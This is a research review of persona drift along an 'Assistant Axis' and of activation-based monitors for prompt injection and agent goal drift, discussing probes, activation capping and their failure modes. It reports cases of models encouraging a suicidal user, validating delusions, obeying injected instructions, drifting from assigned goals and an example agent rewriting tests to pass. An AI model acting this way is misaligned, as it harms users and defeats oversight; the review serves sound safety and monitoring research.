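Personas may drift towards particular states. In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, Ko and Geiping (2026) had models debate 20 controversial topics for 20 turns, with a copy of themselves or a different model. They converted every reply into a text embedding and subtracted the average embedding for its topic. Debates between copies started close together and ended in regions that differed from model to model. Ko and Geiping compare these regions to attractors, the states a physical system settles into. Some debates were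 repeated with three random seeds and ended in similar regions, and the models still separated when both sides had a neutral role.

The separation score in their main results is weaker evidence. It divides the average squared distance between two models' final replies by the first model's own spread, and Ko and Geiping take values above 1 to mean that the regions are separate. However,

average squared distance = squared distance between the centres + spread of A + spread of B

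so the score can never be below 1. Two models with the same centre and equal spreads would score 2, and four of the eight models scored less than that. The repeated debates are more convincing.

When different models debated, they moved towards each other's regions by different amounts. Claude Haiku had a strong pull on its partners, while GPT-4.1 nano was easily pulled. A persona can therefore move because of the other model as well as the length of the conversation. These measurements come from text, so they don't show whether the activations move in the same way.

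### From traits to an Assistant Axis

Activation-based monitors replace the judge model with a projection. Researchers had already steered models along directions for traits such as sycophancy when Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced persona vectors in 2025, which are directions for single character traits. Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (2026), in *Surfacing Neural Activations Over Multi-Turn Conversation Improves User Calibration*, built them for six traits in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. For each trait, they used five pairs of system prompts, one asking for the trait and the other for its opposite, and 40 questions. Llama answered every combination, giving 400 responses, and a judge model removed those that did not show the intended behaviour. The researchers averaged the activations over each response and then over each group. For sycophancy, the vector is

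v = mean for sycophantic responses − mean for honest responses

and the score of an activation a is

s = (a · v) / ‖v‖²

Dividing by the squared length puts all traits on the same scale, because moving from one group's mean to the other's always changes the score by 1.

Karny and colleagues read the score at the last token of the user's message, so it is available before the reply begins. To check it, they wrote new system prompts that asked for each trait at levels from 1 to 10. The scores followed the requested level with an R² of at least 0.90 for every trait. This shows that the vectors measure traits the model has been told to show, but a trait that develops over twenty turns without instruction might look different in the activations.

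*Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) tested whether persona vectors affect a model only because any large change to its activations would. It compared them with random directions and with vectors computed from shuffled labels. At the same strength, these controls had almost no effect on the trait, while the effect of the real vectors was 3 to 10 times as large.

Lu and colleagues wanted to measure how far a model is from its default character, regardless of which character it moves towards. They worked with Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B, and started with a list of 275 roles, including editor, jester, ghost and hive. Each role had five system prompts, and each prompt was paired with the same 240 questions, giving 1,200 responses per role. A judge model sorted the responses by whether the model had played the role fully, partly or not at all.

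If at least ten responses fell into the "fully" or "partly" group, the researchers averaged the activations over all their response tokens, usually at the middle layer. The result was a role vector. They obtained a default vector in the same way, from 1,200 responses given without a system prompt or with a neutral one such as "Respond as yourself". The Assistant Axis is the difference:

Assistant Axis = default vector − mean of the fully played role vectors

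A higher projection means a more Assistant-like response. As a two-dimensional example, suppose the default is at (4, 1), an angel at (1, 2) and a demon at (1, 0). The two roles average (1, 1), and subtracting that from the default gives the axis, (3, 0). After the axis is scaled to length 1, the default has a projection of 4, and the angel and the demon each have a projection of 1. The two roles differ only in the second dimension, which doesn't affect the projection.

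The role vectors support the choice of axis. Principal component analysis finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. In all three models, the first component ran from characters such as bards and ghosts to ones such as consultants and reviewers, with the default Assistant almost at the consultant end. This component's cosine similarity with the Assistant Axis was above 0.71 at the middle layer. But the components of this persona space explained only 19 to 34 per cent of the variation in activations on ordinary chat responses, so personas account for a limited part of what activations contain.

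Steering shows that the models use the direction. When Lu and colleagues steered activations away from the Assistant end, the models more readily took on other identities. When asked to act as a debugger, Qwen normally said it was a language model, but after steering it introduced itself as a human developer called Alex Carter. Stronger steering often produced mystical, theatrical prose. Steering towards the Assistant end made jailbreaks that assign a harmful persona succeed less often.

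### Fifteen turns along the axis

To follow the projection through conversations, Lu and colleagues had another model play the user in four kinds of conversation: coding, writing, therapy-like talks and philosophical discussions about AI. For each kind, they invented five users with 20 topics each, which gave 100 conversations of up to 15 turns. At each turn, they averaged the activations over the response tokens and over all conversations that reached that turn, then projected the average onto the axis. They ran the experiment three times, with Kimi K2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 as the user.

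The projection drifted slightly but stayed in the Assistant's range throughout coding and writing conversations. It fell much further in therapy and philosophy conversations. This happened in all three target models with all three simulated users, so it does not depend on how one model plays a distressed person. People read all the transcripts to check that they sounded natural, but Lu and colleagues acknowledge that real users may behave differently.

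They also grouped the user messages that came before the highest and lowest projections. Requests for checklists, technical explanations, edits and practical advice kept the projection high. It was low after messages that revealed emotional distress, pressed the model to reflect on itself, demanded that it describe its experience, or asked for writing in a particular voice. In the running conversation, the assistant's reply to the bereavement would probably have a low projection even if its condolences were appropriate, and the projection would probably rise again when the conversation returned to the header row.

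### Accumulated drift or a reaction to the last message

The projection may fall because drift builds up or because the latest message calls for a different kind of reply. Lu and colleagues embedded about 15,000 user messages for each model and used linear regression on the embeddings to predict the projection of the reply that followed. The latest message predicted the reply's projection well (R² of 0.53 to 0.77) but barely predicted the change in projection from the previous reply (R² of 0.10).

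The second figure may look like evidence that earlier turns matter, but it can arise without any memory at all. Suppose the latest message fully determined the position, and neighbouring positions had a correlation of ρ because users tend to stay on a subject. In a simple linear model, predicting the change from the current position would give

R² = (1 − ρ) / 2

which is 0.10 when ρ is 0.8. A message about grief predicts a low projection, but if the previous message was also about grief, the projection hardly moves.

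One of the case studies also suggests that the projection reacts to the user's messages. The first message told Qwen to play an information broker who helps with insider trading, and the projection started low. It fell further when the user asked about the character's background, and rose when the user asked for explanations and practical advice. Qwen had consistently given unethical information before, but once the projection was back in the Assistant's range, it refused to help with a fake passport in half of the repeated runs.

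Drift can build up over a conversation even if the model only reacts to each message, because each message depends on the previous reply. In another case study, a simulated user came to believe that Qwen was becoming conscious. Qwen told the user, "You're not losing touch with reality", and the user's next messages went further. The transcript then contains the escalation, so the model may be able to keep drifting without a lasting internal state.

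In *Many Are My Names*, Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues (2026) used sparse autoencoders to compare a model answering as the Assistant, playing an assigned character, and writing a story. They found features that separate the detached Assistant from immersed role-play and storytelling, a state they call Immersive Simulation Mode. Strong emotion from the user sometimes activated this mode even when the model had no role to play, and the Assistant then became theatrical. Models may differ in how quickly this happens, since Gemma-3-4B entered the mode at once while Llama-3.1-8B drifted into it over several turns. The researchers consider this shift a feature-level counterpart of drift along the Assistant Axis.

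A direct test would be to send the same message at turn 2 and turn 14 of otherwise similar conversations. If the reply at turn 14 had a lower projection, the earlier turns would have contributed to the difference. To separate the effect of the conversation's length from that of its content, the earlier turns could be emotional in one version and about code in another.

The regression also suggests that a monitor could estimate much of the projection without reading activations. Lu and colleagues used a small embedding model with 0.6 billion parameters, and its embedding of the user's message alone explained 53 to 77 per cent of the variation in the projection. Part of this success probably came from distinguishing code from therapy, since the messages came from all four kinds of conversation. Reading activations is worthwhile only if the remaining variation includes useful information, for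 example that a reply was more intimate than the message called for, but it could be mostly noise. Lu and colleagues did not test whether the projection predicts harmful behaviour better than the user's message or the text of the reply does.

### Distance from the Assistant and harm

Lu and colleagues tested the link to harm with two-turn conversations. They combined the 275 roles with 10 harmless questions to make 2,750 first turns. They then followed each first turn with 440 harmful requests, such as one for ransomware strategies, and recorded how often the model gave a harmful answer. First turns further from the Assistant tended to lead to harmful answers more often, with a correlation of 0.39 to 0.52. The projection therefore accounts for 15 to 27 per cent of the variation in the rate of harmful answers.

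The reading is most useful at the Assistant end, where harmful answers were very rare. A low projection is much less informative, because playing an angel and playing a demon took the model about equally far from the Assistant, but the model gave harmful answers more often as the demon. Lu and colleagues conclude that leaving the default persona makes harmful traits possible but not certain. The openings also stated the role in plain text, so a classifier could have gotten a good clue from reading "You are a demon", without using activations.

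A monitor could add a second reading that identifies the new character. *Social Priors* (2026), which studies how descriptions of an AI system's users affect its trust and cooperation, compared changes in Qwen3-32B's activations with the 275 role directions and 240 trait directions that Lu and colleagues released. It first removed the Assistant Axis from both the changes and the directions, so a role could not score highly just for being unlike the Assistant. With this method, the angel and the demon in the earlier example would have opposite readings. *Social Priors* was not designed to test whether such readings would identify harmful drift in ordinary conversations.

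### Keeping the projection in range

Lu and colleagues also used the axis to prevent drift. Their method, activation capping, sets a minimum for the projection:

h ← h − v · min(h · v − τ, 0)

Here h is the activation at one token, v is the axis scaled to length 1, and τ is the minimum projection. If τ is 2 and the projection is 0.5, the formula adds 1.5 times v, which raises the projection to 2. A projection of 3 stays as it is. The researchers had to apply the formula at several layers at once, and the best results came from layers 46 to 53 of Qwen's 64 and layers 56 to 71 of Llama's 80.

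On jailbreaks that assign a persona, capping reduced the rate of harmful responses by nearly 60 per cent without lowering performance on four tests of ability. Anthropic's summary gives the reduction as roughly 50 per cent. Lu and colleagues chose the layers and the minimum using these same jailbreaks and tests, so the benefit on new prompts might be smaller. They also replayed their case studies with capping, using the same user messages. In one, Llama had originally encouraged a user who wanted to leave the world behind. With capping, it responded to signs of distress by suggesting contact with other people.

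The best minimum was roughly the default Assistant's average projection. If ordinary responses are spread evenly around that average, about half would fall below it and be adjusted slightly. An alarm set at this minimum would therefore flag too many normal replies to be useful.

Two later results show that restoring the projection does not always restore the behaviour. Ding and colleagues pushed Qwen 3 32B's activations back towards the Assistant at layer 32 after a coding session. The projection recovered as they pushed harder, but the judge's score for assistant-like answers fell by 0.24. They tried only four strengths, including zero, at one layer well below those that Lu and colleagues capped, so a better intervention might have succeeded. In *Social Priors*, capping did not remove the difference in how much money the model was expected to transfer. The difference was 2.26 with capping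 and 1.77 without it.

### How well the axis would work as an alarm

#### Lead time

In the case studies, the projection fell slowly before the worst replies, which is promising. But the researchers picked these conversations to show drift, and the text was often getting worse at the same time. In the conversation that ended with Llama encouraging suicide, the model had already told the user that it had never interacted with anyone like them.

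None of these studies measured lead time. To measure it, researchers would set an alarm threshold using harmless conversations, then count the turns between the first alarm and the first harmful reply. An average over a whole reply is available only after the reply ends, so it could warn about the next turn but couldn't stop the current reply. That would require a running average or a reading taken before the reply begins, like the one Karny and colleagues use.

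#### False alarms

The published trajectories are averages over up to 100 conversations, and individual conversations can overlap even when the averages are far apart. If therapy conversations averaged one standard deviation below coding conversations, and both were normally distributed, a threshold that flagged half of the therapy conversations would also flag 16 per cent of the coding ones. Lu and colleagues did not report a false-alarm rate for individual conversations.

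False alarms could be a more serious problem, because most emotional conversations may be harmless. If the axis responds to the subject of a conversation, it would trigger an alarm both when a model comforts someone well and when it encourages them to cut off their friends. A fair test would need matched conversations without drift. It should also check the axis at late turns, because Lu and colleagues extracted it from answers to single questions, and it might reverse in a long conversation, as factuality directions can.

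#### Requested role-play

The axis measures distance from the default persona, so it cannot show whether the user asked for the new one. If a novelist wanted the model to speak as a ghost for fifty turns, the projection would be low throughout, though nothing would be wrong. Requests for a particular voice were among the messages that lowered the projection most, even without an assigned role. None of the studies measured how often monitoring the axis would raise false alarms on legitimate role-play.

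SAE features may help a little. In Gemma-3-4B, Danilov and colleagues found that the Assistant shares many more features with assigned characters than with characters in a written story (44 versus 7 at the middle of the three layers they studied). A monitor might use the shared features to check that an assistant is still present behind the character. But the features for immersion were active in requested role-play as well as in drift, so the monitor would still need to read the user's instructions. It could then compare the persona with the one the user requested instead of the default.

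#### Whole turns or single tokens

Der and colleagues note evidence that persona-related signals are spread over many tokens, and both persona vectors and the Assistant Axis are built from averages over responses. This makes averaging over a turn a natural choice for detecting drift, but it does not show that averaging works better than reading single tokens. Der and colleagues compared turn-level and token-level features by how well they described a turn, not by how well they detected drift. Lu and colleagues averaged over the reply, while Karny and colleagues read one token before it, but they used different models and directions, so their results cannot show which method works better.

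A direct comparison would use one axis on one set of labelled conversations. It could compare the last token of the user's message, the average over the reply, the highest average over a short window, and the tokens at paragraph breaks. Because lapses in the care sessions lasted only about two turns on average, the test should score each turn as well as the whole conversation.

### Use outside the original experiments

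Researchers have reused the released axis and role vectors, as in the work with Qwen, but mostly to study different questions. They have not repeated the experiment with therapy and philosophy conversations on real users. Lu and colleagues tested only open-weight models, none of them at the frontier, and switched off Qwen's reasoning mode, so the result may not carry over to current assistants that reason at length before they reply.

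Some people have used such readings while chatting. Anthropic and Neuronpedia, a platform for interpretability research, have a public demo that shows the projection for an ordinary model and a capped one. Karny and colleagues showed trait scores to participants in a study of 246 people, who had to predict and then evaluate a chatbot's behaviour. A display that updated after every turn helped more than a fixed one, by about a third of a standard deviation. The study tested people's judgement and did not use an automatic alarm.

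Developers also monitor their own models' activations. One of Anthropic's safety reports on a Claude model includes large-scale monitoring of activations on transcripts from reinforcement learning. No user is waiting for a reply during training, so a false alarm only wastes a reviewer's time.

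## Detecting task changes and goal drift

An assistant can keep its persona and still work on the wrong thing. A task change is any switch in what the model is working on, whether or not the user asked for it. Goal drift is the narrower case in which the model departs from its assigned objective although nobody with authority asked it to. Most of the evidence comes from agents, models that work through a task in many steps by calling tools such as a file editor or an email client.

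### Four cases

Suppose the assistant in the running conversation is an agent that can access the user's files and email, and the user has told it to fix the script without altering the data files. Its work could change in four ways.

| Case | Example | What a monitor should do |
|---|---|---|
| The user changes the task | "Leave the script. Please draft a notice for the funeral." | Record the new task |
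| Outside text injects a task | A comment in a downloaded file tells the agent to email the customer list to a stranger | Raise an alarm before the email goes out |
| The agent loses track of a constraint | Forty steps later, the agent edits a data file | Raise an alarm and restore the constraint |
| The working objective shifts under pressure | After failed tests and messages about a deadline, the agent starts rewriting the tests so that they pass | Raise an alarm once the shift is clear |

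The last three are goal drift only if the agent acts on them, so an agent that reads the planted comment and carries on with the script has not drifted. *Intent-Aware Protection for AI Agents* (Copty, Haiby and colleagues, 2026) treats an injected instruction as an attempt to cause drift, which succeeds only when the agent's behaviour goes outside its permitted bounds.

Detecting a change does not show which case has occurred, because the request for a funeral notice and the request to email the customer list both introduce a new task and so may move the activations in a similar way. The two requests differ in the authority of whoever wrote them. A speaker probe is a poor guide to authority, because the role probes of Ye and colleagues responded to style more than to role markers. *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (Gupta and Tembey, 2026) reports that Ye and colleagues also found that injections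 succeeded 2 per cent of the time when the probe rated the text least user-like and 70 per cent when it rated the text most user-like. A speaker probe would therefore tend to fail on the attacks most likely to work.

A lost constraint may produce no visible change, since the agent is still repairing the script. Pressure may produce many changes, each too small to notice. The same action can also fit any of the four cases. The agent might delete the empty rows from a data file because the user has since allowed it, because it followed a planted comment, because it lost track of the rule, or because deleting them was the quickest way to pass the tests.

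### TaskTracker

The first activation-based work on this problem dealt with injected tasks. Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues (2024), in *Get my drift?*, built TaskTracker, which reads the activation at the last token of the model's input twice, once with only the user's task in the input and once after adding the outside text:

delta = activation(task + outside text) − activation(task alone)

A linear probe then classifies the delta as clean or poisoned. For both readings, the researchers wrapped the input in a request that the model list the tasks it was about to carry out, though they later found that the wrapper may not be necessary.

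The probe's training data consisted of encyclopedia passages, with a harmless extra instruction, such as a trivia question, inserted in half of the cases. The test set also included malicious instructions and jailbreaks, which were not in the training data. On six models with 3.8 to 70 billion parameters, the probe had an AUROC of at least 0.99 at the best layer.

One control shows that the probe was not just detecting an unexpected subject. The poisoned passages told the model to answer a question about the passage, and the clean ones worked a similar question into the prose, as in "you may be wondering". On Phi-3 3.8B, the probe's AUROC was about 0.6 in the early layers and at least 0.99 from the middle layers on. Activations in the later layers therefore differed between an instruction and a question that merely occurs in the text, though imperative wording could account for some of the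 difference.

TaskTracker detects that the model has registered an instruction in the outside text, which is narrower than the method's term, "task drift", suggests. In a variant that scored the distance between the two readings, distances were similar whether or not the model then carried out the injected task. The method can therefore give an early warning, but it will also flag attacks that the model ignores.

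The application runs TaskTracker's probe only when outside text arrives, so the probe never checks a user's follow-up request and can't mistake it for an injected task. This works well where the software knows the origin of every piece of text. It can't detect an agent losing track of a constraint or gradually shifting its goal, because no new document arrives to trigger the probe when the agent goes wrong.

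### Near-perfect scores with other explanations

Later work moved from single documents to agents. In *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States* (2026), Dong, Liu and colleagues trained linear probes to detect whether an agent's latest tool result contained an injection. The probes achieved an AUROC between 0.93 and 0.98 on held-out runs. Two other groups then examined how to interpret such scores.

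*When AUC 0.998 Is Not Enough* (Li, Fan and Zhuang, 2026) tests a probe on a model that reads screenshots of web pages. The probe separated clean pages from pages with a malicious banner at an AUROC of 0.998. But the researchers could not show that it ranked pages with the malicious banner above pages with gibberish in the same font and place, though with only 20 test runs they could have missed a moderate difference. For injections hidden in a page's text, a classifier given only four numbers about the step and the prompt's length scored 1.000, while the probes scored 0.71 and 0.77. One of those four numbers was the difference in length from the clean version of the same page, which no deployed monitor would have.

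Kale and Vishwanath (2026), in *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection*, ran a larger study on six open models. They used AgentDojo, a benchmark that simulates banking, office, Slack and travel applications and plants instructions in their data. In the usual test, the negative cases are other moments in attacked runs, just after the agent has read something harmless. These moments come earlier or later in the run and usually follow shorter tool results. A classifier that used seven position and length features and no activations reached an AUROC of 0.91 to 0.98.

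The researchers therefore compared each attack with harmless cases from the same moment of the same task: a "clean twin" with no injection, and a "look-alike" with the attack's formatting around a harmless notice. They also tested ordinary instructions meant for a human reader, such as a reminder to bring a laptop to a workshop. The table gives the median share of cases that each probe flagged at a threshold of 0.5, first in applications it was trained on and then in new ones.

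| Probe | Clean twins | Look-alikes | Instructions to people | Attacks in plain text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard method | 80% / 70% | 98% / 94% | 90% / 82% | 98% / 95% |
| Different classifier, same data | 59% / 39% | 95% / 81% | 81% / 58% | 97% / 89% |
| That classifier, with twins and look-alikes in training | 17% / 6% | 11% / 10% | 33% / 15% | 96% / 58% |

Most of the drop in false alarms comes from the training data. But in new applications, the retrained probe also missed many more plain-text attacks at this threshold. At a stricter threshold, set to flag 1 per cent of the new application's normal tool results, the standard probe caught 87 per cent of the attacks that had fooled the agent, and the retrained probe caught 74 per cent. The shortcut does the most damage at loose thresholds, so monitor designers should compare probes at the threshold they intend to use.

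Probes for goal drift need the same kind of check, because drifted segments nearly always come late in a run. The equivalent of a clean twin would be the same step in a run where the agent stayed on task.

### Injections that the agent obeys

A monitor of the agent's goal needs to know whether an injection has taken effect. Gupta and Tembey compared five internal signals on two open models, each tested on 2,000 injections and 1,000 harmless prompts. They scored the injections that the model obeyed separately from those it did not:

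| Signal | Qwen3.6, obeyed | Qwen3.6, not obeyed | Gemma 4, obeyed | Gemma 4, not obeyed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention moving away from the user's instruction | 0.95 | 0.69 | 0.89 | 0.64 |
| Probe for exposure to an injection in a tool result | 0.87 | 0.81 | 0.86 | 0.62 |
| Resemblance of the outside text to a system message | 0.82 | 0.63 | 0.80 | 0.76 |
| Words the model is disposed to say | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.79 |
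| Probe for injected text at the final token | 0.64 | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.98 |

The figures are AUROCs. The attention signal was best at detecting injections that worked, probably because a model has to draw on the injected text to follow it. The final-token probe was best at detecting those that failed. This probe had the highest overall score on Gemma, so a team that tested its monitor on all injections together could choose it and get weaker detection of successful attacks, which matter most.

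The obeyed and ignored injections differ in how they were produced as well as in their outcome, because the researchers rewrote some failed attacks until they worked. These rewrites make up 234 of Gemma's 569 successful attacks, so some of the differences for Gemma could reflect the new wording. Only 53 of Qwen's 800 successes were rewrites, but the attention signal had a similar advantage for Qwen.

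Recognising an injection doesn't guarantee that a model will resist it. Dong and colleagues, cited by Gupta and Tembey, analysed 634 turns in which Qwen3-8B had read an injection and the exposure probe had flagged it. In 47 per cent of them, the model explicitly recognised the risk but did nothing to defend against it. Their probes trained on attack success scored 0.83 to 0.89, compared with 0.96 to 0.98 for their exposure probes on the same model. Whether an agent will comply may not yet be determined at the point where the probe reads its activations.

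### A signal that outlasts the injected text

An agent may act on an injection hundreds of tokens after reading it. Luo and colleagues tested whether their Persistent SAE, whose slow features add up activations over many tokens, could keep the signal available for that long.

The researchers took AgentDojo transcripts of agents based on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct in the banking, travel and workspace applications. The positive cases were all failed attacks, in which an injection was present but the agent did not complete the attacker's action. This prevented the probe from succeeding just by detecting a suspicious bank transfer. The negative cases had no injection. They trained a linear probe at the last token of the untrusted span, then applied it without retraining at intervals up to 350 tokens later.

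The fast features and ordinary SAEs gave the strongest signal at the end of the span, but their accuracy fell towards chance further past it. The slow features kept a clearer signal at those distances, probably because the later text kept reactivating them, as it does when they track a subject.

The activations came from layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, a much smaller model than the Llama agent, and were recorded while Gemma read the finished transcripts. The experiment therefore shows what one model retains about a text that another model wrote. It does not show that the agent retained the injection or that the agent's own state had changed.

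The same applies to their intervention, which affected the judgement of the model reading the transcript after the agent's actions were already fixed. They asked Gemma-2-2B whether the transcript should be flagged and shifted the model's activation along a direction built from the probe's features. The direction from slow features most consistently raised the model's preference for "yes" over "no".

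Using failed attacks is also a limitation. The agent avoided the attacker's goal in every positive case, so the probe learned to detect exposure to an injection, and the data included no completed case of goal drift. An agent that declines an instruction may also comment on it in its next message, which would add evidence in the text for later readings to pick up. Look-alikes like those Kale and Vishwanath used would show how much of the signal comes from the attack's formatting.

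### Drift in long agent runs

Injections are the easiest case to study because the experimenter knows where the change begins. Behavioural studies cover more gradual changes. In 2025, Arike and colleagues introduced a simulation in which an agent manages a stock portfolio under a fixed goal while messages and news push it towards a conflicting one. Several models drifted over long runs, which the researchers attributed mainly to the models continuing patterns in their own context.

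Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, repeated the test with newer models. They measured drift at each step as

drift = 0.5 − 0.5 × (money in stocks that fit the goal − money in stocks that conflict with it) / total budget

If 70 per cent of the budget fits the goal and 30 per cent conflicts with it, drift is 0.3. Under 30 steps of pressure to cut emissions, GPT-4o-mini drifted from its goal of profit, while the newer models, including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen3-235B, stayed at or near zero.

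This resistance often failed when the models took over a run that had already drifted. Menon and colleagues gave each model the transcript of GPT-4o-mini's 30 steps and let it continue for 10 more. Qwen3-235B and the non-reasoning version of Gemini 2.5 Flash generally drifted further. The reasoning versions of Gemini and Claude usually identified the right goal but had trouble returning to it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini recovered consistently. The ranking of the models in the middle is uncertain because there were ten runs per condition and results differed widely between runs. An emergency-room simulation suggested that the effect depends heavily on the setting.

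Some agents had the right goal and still acted against it. In another experiment, the system prompt instructed the agent to minimise emissions for a time and then switch to profit. After taking over from GPT-4o-mini, most models bought profitable stocks with new money but kept the old environmental ones. A probe that correctly detected "maximise profit" in their activations would have missed this problem. GPT-5-mini drifted when it was not explicitly told to use the whole budget, including stocks it already held, and stopped drifting when it was. Apparent drift can therefore be a reasonable reading of a vague task.

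Research on agent memory also covers losing track of a constraint. *Can Agent Memory Systems Track Evolving State?* (Fan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses "state drift" for cases in which an updated fact is in the context but the agent acts on an old or incomplete version. DeepSeek-V4-Flash got 36 of 306 questions wrong on a set where the prompt always included the necessary facts. Judge models attributed 16 of those errors to state drift, or about 5 per cent of all the questions. Human annotators tended to find fewer such cases than the judge models did.

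To get more reliable labels, Fan and colleagues built StateMemBench, a set of 234 long conversations generated from lists of updates, so that a program can compute the right answer. Its scoring separates answers based on superseded facts from other mistakes. Some errors arise because one fact depends on another. For example, if a project needs five outside annotators because its total is 1,600, a change in the total may make the five wrong too. The benchmark also includes conversations in which the earlier answer is still right, to catch systems that discard old facts too readily. The best existing method they tested on DeepSeek-V4-Flash gave the current answer 20.5 per cent of the time, and their own method raised this to 36.3 per cent.

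### Reading the goal itself

Only a few studies have tried to read a goal directly from activations, and they use short, controlled tasks. In *Goal Encoding in LLMs*, Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen-2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct programming tasks with two to four listed parts, such as checking a list of words for palindromes. They looked for attention heads whose output, when copied from a C++ prompt into a Python prompt, made the model start the C++ prompt's task in Python. They selected 122 heads.

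The researchers summed these heads' outputs at one token and inserted the sum into a separate run of the same model, which had to describe the coming operation in words. The description matched the operation about 60 per cent of the time when the token was at the end of the line before the relevant code, and over 90 per cent of the time when it was the indentation that starts the next line.

The heads' output stayed recognisable while the model wrote the code for that part, and faded towards the end. Sen Sharma and colleagues argue that the model keeps re-reading the goal from the task description and comparing it with the code written so far, rather than carrying the goal forward. Halfway through a part, they changed what the heads read from the description, and the model switched to a different part. This supports their explanation for tasks whose description is still in the context. If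 an agent's software shortens a long history and drops the rule about data files, the model would be unable to re-read that rule.

A monitor that read only these heads could still miss a goal, because the model evidently has other ways to get the same information. Blocking the 122 heads from attending to the task left most of the model's ability intact, and ability fell sharply only when 250 heads were blocked.

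Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, probed GPT-OSS-20B as it moved through small grids towards a marked square. Before the model reasoned about a move, its activations held a rough map with the goal's location and several planned moves. Afterwards, they mostly reflected the next move. Reading activations only at the end of the reasoning may therefore show what the agent will do next but little about why. A detour also doesn't always mean that the agent has a new goal. The agent picked up a useless key in 17 per cent of runs, yet reached the marked square in nearly all of them.

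Nobody appears to have published a study that reads an agent's goal from its activations over hundreds of steps and tests whether the readings detect gradual drift.

### What a segment-level goal monitor would need

#### A reference for the authorised task

An agent's run already divides into steps, each with some reasoning, a tool call and a result, so a monitor could take one reading of the agent's goal per step. It would need a reference to compare each reading with. Copty and colleagues build an "Intent Profile" from the organisation's policies, the agent's role and the developer's configuration. It lists the agent's purpose, permitted tasks, tools, data and prohibited behaviour. On more than 10,000 AgentDojo runs, a detector given the transcript and this profile reached an AUROC of 0.949, compared with 0.897 with the raw configuration instead of the profile and 0.843 with neither.

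The profile leaves out the user's current request because users can ask for things the agent should not do. The profile could show that emailing the customer list is not allowed, but not that the agent is repairing the wrong script. A goal monitor would need a second record with the current task and its constraints. The method of Sen Sharma and colleagues produces a description in words, which a judge model could compare with both records, but nobody has tried this.

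#### Updates when the task changes

The software that passes messages to the agent can identify which ones came from the user, so it can update the record without a speaker probe. It must also determine whether a new request replaces the old task or only pauses it, a distinction that Grosz and Sidner's stack captures.

An outdated record of the goal can hide a failure as well as cause false alarms. In one test, Menon and colleagues changed the goal in the system prompt after 15 steps, but Qwen3-235B and the non-reasoning version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing the old one. A monitor that still had the old goal on record, or that looked only for changes in the activations, would have missed the failure.

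Updating one fact in memory can make other facts out of date. Fan and colleagues' memory method records which facts depend on others and marks the dependent facts for checking when a fact changes. It raised accuracy on StateMemBench by 32 to 67 percentage points when added to six existing memory and retrieval systems. The benchmark makes every dependency explicit, which real users often won't do.

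#### Labelled cases of gradual drift

The most detailed labels so far cover injections. *DriftNet* (Pinjari and Saint-Germain, 2026) uses a benchmark of 12,536 synthetic agent runs in which every step is labelled as benign, the point of injection, hijacked, or an injection that the agent resisted. A small model was trained on part of the benchmark and tested on 1,722 other runs. Using only the logs, it found the exact injection point in 98.7 per cent of attacked runs and flagged none of the 218 runs in which the agent resisted. However, all the runs came from one generator, and 87 per cent of them could be classified correctly just by looking up which fictional company they belonged to. The runs are also only 3 to 11 steps long, so they contain no slow drift.

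The stock-trading simulation could supply some of the missing cases. Its drift score gives every step a graded label, and Qwen3-235B has public weights and drifts readily after a bad transcript. Researchers could record the model's activations during those runs and during matched runs that follow a sound transcript of the same length. The test where the system prompt changes would add cases in which the change of goal is authorised. The comparison should include a text-only detector, since the inherited drift is already visible in the transcript.

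These runs would also show which earlier reading a monitor should compare with the current one. Suppose drift moves a projection by 0.05 at each of 40 steps, and the alarm threshold is a change of 0.5. A monitor that compared each step with the one before would never raise an alarm, but one that compared each step with the reading taken just after the last authorised instruction would raise an alarm at step 10. Ordinary progress through a task also moves the activations, so the threshold would have to come from runs of similar length in which the agent kept to its goal.
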